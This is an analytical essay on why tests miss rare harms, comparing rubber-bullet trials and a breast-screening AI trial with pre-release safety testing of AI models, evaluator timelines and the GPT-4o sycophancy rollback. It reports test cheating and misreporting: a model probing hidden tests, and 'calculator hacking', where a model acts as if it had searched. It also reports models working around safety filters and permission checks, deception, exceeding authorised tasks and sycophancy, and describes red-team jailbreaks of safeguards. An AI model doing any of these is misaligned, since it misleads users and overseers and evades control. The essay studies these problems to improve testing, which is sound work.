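To be fairly sure of seeing one death, Porton Down would have had to fire almost as many rounds as soldiers and police fired during the weapon's entire service. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two deaths. The 95% interval for the death rate runs from about 1 in 136,000 to 1 in 4,600, so the number of firings needed could be anywhere from 14,000 to 400,000.

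The same arithmetic applies to the weapon's first year and a half, when 16,990 rounds killed nobody. By the rule of three, this showed only that the death rate was below about 1 in 5,700. At the surgeons' rate, there was a 36% chance of firing that many rounds without a death. So the two deaths within three months in 1972 could have happened even if neither the round nor the way soldiers used it had become more dangerous, though either may have.

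Injuries look easier to test for, at least in the number of rounds needed. Some injured people avoided hospital, so the true rate was probably higher than 1 in 825 and the number of firings needed lower than 2,500. A test range could fire that many rounds. But no laboratory could make the firings "comparable", because that would mean shooting at people in a riot, from the distances and in the state of mind of soldiers under attack.

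### What a trial of 106,000 women left open

Medical researchers can count outcomes in people, but they still have too little data when the outcome is rare. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI sorted the X-rays into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

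The trial's results were fairly clear on detection and false alarms. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The two groups had the same rate of false alarms.

Its main outcome, interval cancer, was much rarer. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a fall of 12%. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI might have cut interval cancers by as much as 35% or increased them by as much as 18%. The investigators had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could exclude an increase of 20%, and the result narrowly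 met that standard.

The uncertainty is so large because, among 106,000 women, the comparison was between roughly 82 cancers and 93. By a rough calculation, the trial would have needed about 570,000 women for the same 12% difference to be statistically significant. On the published figures, the better detection rate came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, roughly 340 against 260, and only slightly from having fewer appear later, so it is little evidence about interval cancers.

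Comparisons between types of baton round have the same problem. Showing that one type kills 12% less often than another would take far more firings than observing a single death from either.

### Energy limits and animals

Weapons researchers can't count deaths among test subjects, so they measure something that is supposed to predict death. Each shot at a sensor gives a speed and an energy, so a few dozen shots can describe a round quite well, while a few dozen yes-or-no results would be almost useless. Researchers then use tests on animals and corpses to link energy to injury. This method is sensible, but its result depends on that link, and firing more shots at the sensor doesn't make the link more reliable.

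Energy alone is a poor measure of danger because bodies differ. One common alternative, the Blunt Criterion, takes some of this into account. It appears in an unlikely place, *A Dynamical Analysis of the Suitability of Prehistoric Spheroids*, whose subject is whether round stones from a South African cave would have made good missiles. The criterion is

ln(*E* / (*W*^⅓ × *T* × *D*)),

where *E* is the energy of the impact in joules, *W* the person's mass in kilograms, *T* the thickness of the body wall in centimetres and *D* the width of the projectile in centimetres. Take a child with half an adult's mass and a body wall three quarters as thick. The same shot gives the child the score of an adult hit with 1.7 times the energy. A single energy limit based on grown men would therefore be too high for many of the people whom soldiers in Belfast and Derry actually hit.

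Researchers have not agreed on what to measure when testing whether a projectile will injure an eye. Fierz lists mass, speed, force, momentum, energy, energy per unit of area and pressure inside the eye among the candidates. Small, fast projectiles do more harm than large, slow ones with similar energy, so a limit on total energy would allow some of the most harmful projectiles. Pigs' eyes withstand more energy than human eyes before they rupture, so a projectile that leaves a pig's eye intact might rupture a person's. Some researchers think dead eyes decay too quickly to be used to test for damage to the lens or retina, though others have found fairly consistent patterns of injury in them.

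Even the basic measurements can be unreliable. Rezende-Neto and colleagues tabulated published studies of chest injuries. A 1972 study in their table gives a speed of 116.5 metres per second for a 150-gram rubber bullet, while a 1975 study gives 73 metres per second for a 140-gram one. The first bullet would carry more than two and a half times as much energy as the second. One of the speeds is presumably wrong, and a safety limit in joules is little help to someone who calculates the bullet's energy from the wrong speed.

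### A rare reply among three billion messages

AI developers have one advantage over Porton Down. They can put 100,000 questions to a model without hurting anybody. But people use these models far more often than soldiers fired baton rounds, so harms too rare to appear in a test can happen every day.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often the company's GPT-5.4 model broke content rules in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It broke the self-harm rules in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, or about 1 in 27,000. A tester would need to send about 81,000 ordinary messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply. A test of 1,000 messages would have a 96% chance of finding none.

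People were sending ChatGPT more than three billion messages a day in August 2025, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 replies, that is about 111,000 rule-breaking replies on self-harm every day. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. If messages have grown in step with users, the daily figure is closer to 190,000.

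Both totals are rough. The rate comes from one family of models and leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files. An automated grader decided which replies broke the rules, and a reply that breaks a rule may not have hurt anyone. But people in distress must receive far more than their share of these replies, so the average may understate the danger to them.

A clean result in a short test would not have ruled out a large number of bad replies. If 1,000 ordinary messages produce no bad replies, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad replies at about 0.3%. At three billion messages a day, that rate would mean nine million bad replies a day.

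Williams and colleagues also audited about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 after its release, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. If the audit could notice a new problem from a single example, the rule of three would exclude any problem more common than about 1 in 233,000. They explicitly assumed instead that the audit would reliably notice a problem only after ten examples, and they allowed for up to ten different new problems. These assumptions weakened the limit to about 1 in 35,000, so a new problem as common as the self-harm replies would have been only just detectable. Their main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught one fairly common behaviour in an earlier model.

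### Forecasting what the test was too small to show

Several groups have tried to learn more from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, started from the fact that requests a model refuses can differ in how likely it is to answer them. For example, a model may refuse two requests for dangerous instructions but have a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering one and a 1 in a billion chance of answering the other. Measuring those chances gives a tester information even when every reply is a refusal.

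Researchers estimated the chance *p* that each request in a test set would produce a harmful response, then looked at the ten most dangerous requests. For the most dangerous request, −log(−log *p*) rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They extended this line from a test of 900 requests to forecast *p* for the most dangerous request among 90,000. For misuse involving chemical and biological substances, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

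Forecasts of the most dangerous request were less accurate over a wider range of test sizes. They came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the average error was about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. These errors mostly involved tiny probabilities, where being wrong by a large factor may not matter much. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. Most of the experiments also measured only the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence, although it could word the same instructions in many ways.

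Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, dealt with the last problem by making a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They altered its internal activity so that it gave harmful answers often, then corrected for the change by weighting each answer:

weight = probability of the answer from the real model ÷ probability of the answer from the unsafe copy.

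Suppose the unsafe copy answers harmfully half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely from the real model. The real model's rate is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about that size, whereas ordinary testing would need 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. Their estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, and so far they have tried it on fairly small models answering single questions. It can also miss a kind of harm that the unsafe copy rarely produces.

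*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event without internal access to the model by breaking the event into steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those replies is very long, and one in ten of the very long replies is extreme, then an extreme reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The test can estimate each step from a modest sample because one in ten is not rare. As few as 200 trials were enough for an estimate. But the behaviours studied were excessively long and repetitive replies, which waste money and rarely hurt anyone, and a mathematical procedure generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

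That leaves a gap in all three methods. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger samples from the same source of requests, and never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They did not test whether the forecasts hold when users start asking for different things.

Williams and colleagues provide the most useful evidence because they could compare their forecasts with how the models behaved after release. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the final reply and had the new model write another one. Graders then counted the bad replies, which gave the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed the final forecasts after the release, but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. Over three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real figure. For self-harm, they predicted 5.5 per 100,000 and the real figure was 3.7.

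The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. But it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

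OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company has started using the method in its safety reviews before release. The method won't find the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it would be just under 10%, and raising that chance to 95% would take 30 million conversations.

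### More trials, or more kinds of trial

A tester can repeat the same trials or try new situations. The rule of three treats these as equivalent because it depends only on the number of trials, but they can differ enormously in how likely they are to reveal a danger. Suppose a product is dangerous in one situation in 100 and always does harm there. Testing ten randomly chosen situations 1,000 times each takes 10,000 trials but has less than a 10% chance of including a dangerous situation, while testing 300 randomly chosen situations once each has a 95% chance.

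Language models can be almost this uneven. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently". A tester could have tried the first wording 10,000 times without seeing a harmful answer, and still have learned almost nothing about how the model would respond to the second.

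Repeating a test is still useful because the same situation can cause harm on one try and not on another. When Angell and colleagues asked a small Llama model from Meta 313 harmful questions once each, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each question, it had answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once. A good test needs both repetition and variety, but if there is only time for one, variety is usually the better choice, since a tester who finds a dangerous situation can repeat it later.

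Porton Down most needed to vary its tests. Bouncing a few dozen rounds off a road surface at targets the height of a child would have been more informative than firing another hundred at the abdomens and chests of sheep.

Some harms also take time to appear, and repeating or varying a test does not reveal them sooner. The Swedish trial enrolled its last women in December 2022 and published its results on interval cancers in January 2026. Enrolling ten times as many women would have made the results more precise but would not have produced them sooner, because a missed cancer could take up to two years to appear.

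## How long AI models are tested before release

The Army approved the rubber bullet 22 days after Porton Down sent its reports. Outside testers of AI models have often had less time than that just to run their tests. Whether this matters depends on the kind of test, because testers can do much more in a day with some kinds than with others.

### From a trained model to a classification

Developers begin testing a model before it is finished. During training they save copies of it, called checkpoints, and test some of these as well as the final version. They also test a version without safeguards, which indicates what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

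Automated tests are the quickest part. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its published account of the models and their tests, describes about 2,900 investigations in which other AI models tried to get Mythos 5 to behave badly. Most contained many conversations. In another test, Mythos 5 tried 250 times to build a working attack on the Firefox browser. Computers can run such tests at the same time, so they probably take days at most.

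Tests take longer to design, and they go out of date. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and would have needed to write more hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic had used a set of research tasks to rule out that a model could speed up AI development, but it stopped relying on them because Mythos 5 beat the top human standard on all but one.

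Red-teaming, in which experts attack a model's safeguards or try to make it do harm, takes days or weeks. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not a complete one. Trajectory Labs, a company, needed five days to adapt one successful attack to the final safeguards, then searched for roughly five more without finding a method that would unlock everything. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Testing for less than three days can show that safeguards fall short of that standard, but not that they meet it.

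Evidence from people using a model takes the longest to gather. Anthropic's main reason for judging that Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers was that its staff had used the model extensively in their own work and had seen where it failed. When it released Claude Mythos 5.1 three months later, Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence about the new model's behaviour was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model less.

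Company leaders then weigh all this, including the outsiders' results, and decide whether to release the model, sometimes within days. METR received its first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Six days left little time to act on any problems METR reported, though OpenAI also had its own results.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

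In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper they now had "just days" for work that had previously taken several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities came to light only after two months of testing. If that is right, a one-week test of the same model would have missed them.

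OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who ran its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. A former technical employee objected that OpenAI was testing checkpoints rather than the models it released. OpenAI replied that the two were nearly identical. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because "nearly identical" models could still differ in a way that matters.

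GPT-4 is a rather favorable baseline because OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test it in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before the company had serious competitors. It is better to compare how long the same evaluator had with each model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the figures. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which fits the *Financial Times* account. It then had three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, which were released five days after the story appeared. That testing must have started before the story, so bad publicity did not cause the improvement. METR also had three weeks with GPT-5, and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

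An AI model did most of the research for miclchen's list, and miclchen only spot-checked it, but nearly every entry quotes a system card or an evaluator's report. A bigger weakness is that the list can include only cases where somebody published a figure.

### What outside evaluators had in 2026

In early 2026, UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, the shortest period on miclchen's list and one of the most recent. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a week. In April, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, had eight days to test GPT-5.5.

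Evaluators need access to the model as well as time. Most outside evaluators use an API, which lets their software send requests to the model but does not show them its internal workings. Some can also read the model's reasoning, the text it generates before it answers. The table covers five outside evaluations from 2026. The first row comes from miclchen, the row on GPT-5.6 Sol from METR (2026), and the others from Anthropic's system cards.

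| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | Access | Limits the evaluator stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Apollo Research | Not stated; first checkpoint arrived 12 days before release | Two checkpoints | Gave no formal assessment, because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | METR | Not stated | API, plus a little information from Anthropic | Could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities; a more confident assessment needed more time, tests and information |
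| Claude Fable 5, June | UK AISI | A few hours, then about two days | The final cybersecurity safeguards | Interim results from a "compressed testing window"; still testing at release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR | Not stated | API, with raw reasoning and a "railfree" version | No robust measurement of the model's capabilities |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | METR | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning, benchmark scores, an interview | Did not check whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds |

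Only the last row gives a clear total. Apollo's decision is the most useful example for other evaluators to copy. Apollo could have run its existing tests and published the scores, which would have reassured many readers.

METR's own tests were a minor part of its assessment of Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with an Anthropic researcher and what it already knew about earlier models. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and that the model's research judgement was still below expert level. Anthropic's summary accurately called these findings "consistent with" its own classification, but a casual reader could easily think METR had confirmed the classification, which METR had said it was not trying to do.

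UK AISI had no time to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic gave access to comparable American organisations but not to UK AISI, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic has not publicly explained why. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that UK AISI's earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its defences, and that a review after launch comes too late for such changes to be made before release.

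### When more days would not have helped

METR's attempt to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" failed mainly because the model cheated, rather than because testing time was short. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In some tasks, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

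The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Seven months earlier, METR had reported an interval of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Running the same tasks for another two weeks would probably have produced more cheating, so METR needed tasks that the model could not cheat on.

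METR still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well be right, but METR could not have reached it from its own measurements, so it was less independent than a reader might assume.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. They had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

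Testers' access also varies between developers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied whether models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5. Without the reasoning, it is harder for testers to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, so one week of testing with the reasoning may be more useful than three weeks without it.

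METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't answer some questions. For example, finding out whether training is teaching models to hide their misbehaviour from a company's monitoring requires deep access to the company's internal systems. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it ran two longer risk assessment exercises in 2026, from February to March and from August to October. METR now recommends examining developers' internal incidents and controls, which is more like auditing a company than testing a product.

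### Twenty business days

The European Union has come closest to setting a minimum testing time. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its appendix on model evaluations, as miclchen quotes it, describes "at least 20 business days" as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

This is guidance rather than a legal minimum. The phrase "appropriate for most" allows a shorter period if a developer can argue that its case is different. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, the code is also voluntary, although companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

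The code is firmer about who should do the testing. Developers who sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, and must give those evaluators adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal activity, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. Developers are exempt if they have already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if they have made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The first exemption could cover many upgrades to existing models.

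None of the outside evaluations in 2026 with a stated length lasted 20 business days. METR had ten days with Mythos 5.1, and UK AISI had three with Opus 4.6. The closest case was in 2025, when OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, though the evaluation took three weeks. These shortfalls do not show that anyone broke the code, because most testing happens inside the companies and a developer's own evaluations may have run for much longer.

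Four weeks is a sensible amount of time for a team with good tests already in place to run them, look for mistakes and write up the results, but it is far too short for a study of what people can do with a model's help.

### Precaution in biology, and 153 novices

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold for those protections. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies chose the higher category as a precaution because their tests had not ruled it out.

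*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little relevant experience attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned participants to use the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The investigators did not know which group a participant was in.

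AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the core set of tasks, which was the main outcome. About 5.2% of those with AI completed them, compared with 6.6% of those without.

Those percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The trial would have needed about 630 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The AI group did better, however, on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a gap just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

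The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a modest benefit. Because it tested novices, it has little bearing on Anthropic's higher threshold, which is about replacing rare experts.

A precautionary classification means only that the evidence can't exclude danger, which was true in May 2025. But the danger now looks smaller than the companies feared, and the filters that block dangerous biology also block some ordinary students and researchers. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its cybersecurity filters still stopped some harmless requests too. If later trials continue to show little effect, that would be a reason to relax the protections, at least for models no more capable than the ones tested.

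That last condition is hard to meet because the models change so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, it had also released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A developer that waited for the trial's results before classifying its model would have held the model back for more than eight months, by which time it would have been several generations old.

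Slow studies can still help developers interpret fast tests. If a model scores well on written biology tests but barely helps a beginner in the laboratory, the written tests overstate the danger, and developers can adjust how they read the next model's scores. This works only if the new model resembles the old one. A model that could watch beginners through a video camera and guide their hands, for example, might help them in a way that no earlier trial had measured.

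In 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the higher biology threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In this respect its classifications were less precautionary than in 2025, when doubt about the lower threshold had been enough to move a model up.

The difference between the categories mattered less in practice than one might expect from the labels, because the public got the model only as Fable 5, with filters on biology. A cautious developer would have done roughly the same with a model in the higher category. But this makes the label a poorer guide to the danger, since someone who looked only at the category would conclude that little had changed since the previous model.

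### Models that companies held back

Developers sometimes withhold a model from general release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. That August, OpenAI also accepted a delay as a precaution when it partially paused its work on Astra.

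OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal safety tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had shown more deception and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

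OpenAI had a finished product, a release date and several competitors, but it stopped the release because of its own test results. This is strong evidence that safety testing at these companies is not only for show. The Army never did anything comparable with the rubber bullet, even after the surgeons wrote to Porton Down.

But the case is weak evidence of whether the tests are long enough. A model that deceives users noticeably more often than its predecessor has a fairly common fault, and common faults show up quickly. By the rule of three, a test that would easily catch a fault occurring in one conversation in 100 could miss one occurring in one in 100,000. The same testing programme could lead to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and still miss a rare danger in another model.

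### Is calendar time the wrong measure?

In its reply to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI made the serious argument that testing is now much faster. In 2022 a human tester typed questions one at a time, whereas software can now do years of that work over a weekend. A person who spent an hour on each of the 2,900 investigations of Mythos 5 would need about a year and a half. On this view, comparing GPT-4's six months of testing with a later model's two weeks is misleading because it ignores how much more testing now fits into each week.

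Testing also now begins before training ends and continues after release. The EU code (European Commission, 2025) treats risk assessment as continuing throughout a model's life. Each model resembles the one before, so testers begin with a good idea of where to look.

This kind of testing has found behavior that short expert testing would very likely have missed. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1 before release, automated monitoring caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting other AI agents with their permission checks turned off. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. A tester would need at least 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing one event that rare, so the amount of use mattered much more here than the number of days.

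Automation helps less when the test itself is wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic discovered a fault in an automated test that measured how much a model could speed up the training of a small language model. The test ran on whichever type of processor was free, so the scores depended partly on the hardware. The fault affected every earlier run, going back to Claude Opus 4. On fixed hardware, Claude Opus 4.7's speed-up rose from about 35 times to 51. The general finding of rapid progress still held, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. But for about a year the test had produced scores that looked precise and were wrong, and running it more often would not have revealed the fault.

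Reviewing test results also takes time. Transcripts are of little use if nobody examines them, and AI graders can have the same blind spots as the models they grade. METR found Sol's cheating by looking at how the model had reached its answers. If METR had accepted the automatic scores, it would have reported a time horizon of more than 270 hours.

Software also can't substitute for real people in tests of how a model might affect them. One of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model can run a campaign to manipulate public opinion. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people being manipulated were simulated. That was probably the right call, but adding a million more simulated people would not make the result more conclusive. An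 experiment on real people would need volunteers, ethical approval and enough time to see whether any changes in their opinions lasted.

The number of days a model is tested before release is a poor measure of how thoroughly the developer ran its automated tests. It is more useful for judging whether anyone had time to check those tests, attack the safeguards properly or study real users. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. With about six weeks between models, an outside evaluator who spent the EU's 20 business days on each would have about two weeks between evaluations to build new tests.

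## Why AI tests miss harms that appear in use

Testing for longer helps only if the test can reveal the harm. Three recent cases offer a check on how often that is true: a ChatGPT update that flattered people, AI medical devices that their makers recalled soon after approval, and a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents acted against real people. The questions for each case are what somebody claimed about the system, what they tested, what went wrong that the claim covered, and whether a longer test would have revealed it.

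### The update that told people what they wanted to hear

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

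OpenAI had claimed very little about this version. It expected the change to be subtle, so it made no announcement, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. It writes system cards only for big launches. Users could reasonably assume that they still had the product they were used to and that OpenAI's general promises still applied. Those promises covered this fault, because OpenAI explicitly discourages sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the new behaviour clearly contradicted the Model Spec.

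OpenAI had tested the update on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were already researching emotional reliance.

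The only warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking to each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. Most of their concern was about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these concerns, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings as part of its measure of the model. A model trained to win approval will naturally do well on a test of approval, so running the test for longer would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

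A different kind of long test might have worked. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. To measure that change, OpenAI would have had to follow the same people for weeks and ask them something other than whether they liked the last reply. But the flattery was obvious within about two days of the full release, because far more people were using the model and they could complain in their own words. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

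The Army would have done well to listen to the Royal Anglian soldiers who tried the plastic bullet, but that doesn't show that companies should trust their experts' instincts over their data. OpenAI does not report how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If they feel that way about half of all updates, their unease is a reason to run another test but not much of a reason to cancel a release.

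Two of the claims about this episode are only allegations. Fortune reported that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal, and identified differences that might have caused the flattery. Even if the extracts were genuine, they are weak evidence, because OpenAI rewrote those instructions on the Sunday night to limit the damage, so they would have differed whatever the cause. The other allegation is that ChatGPT has seriously hurt people. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits now allege this about the chatbot more generally. In its account of the April update, OpenAI describes bad replies but does not report any injuries.

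The main similarity between the update and the rubber bullet is that the tests of both were unlike real use. The ministry knew that its round could kill. OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk in general, but nothing in its account suggests that it knew this version was sycophantic when it released it. OpenAI also began withdrawing the update after four days and published a detailed explanation four days after that, while the Army used rubber bullets for five years. OpenAI could respond faster partly because a company can replace a chatbot everywhere at once.

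### Medical devices recalled within a year

American hospitals use hundreds of AI devices, for example to read scans. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance is therefore a comparative claim, like "less lethal", with an older device as the baseline. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this route does not require prospective evidence, which researchers gather by trying the device on new patients and recording what happens.

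*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events, according to MedTech Dive. The most common causes were wrong diagnoses or measurements, followed by functions that were slow or stopped working. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

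The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. The recalled devices had about three recalls each, so a few products with repeated recalls could account for many of the early ones. The figure also tends to overstate how early recalls come, because many AI devices are new. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 by July 2025, according to TechTarget, and the list is growing quickly. A device that reached the market in 2024 has not been on sale long enough to be recalled in its third year. The study's survival curve is a better guide to timing because it shows how many devices of each age are still free of recalls, counting only those that have been on sale that long.

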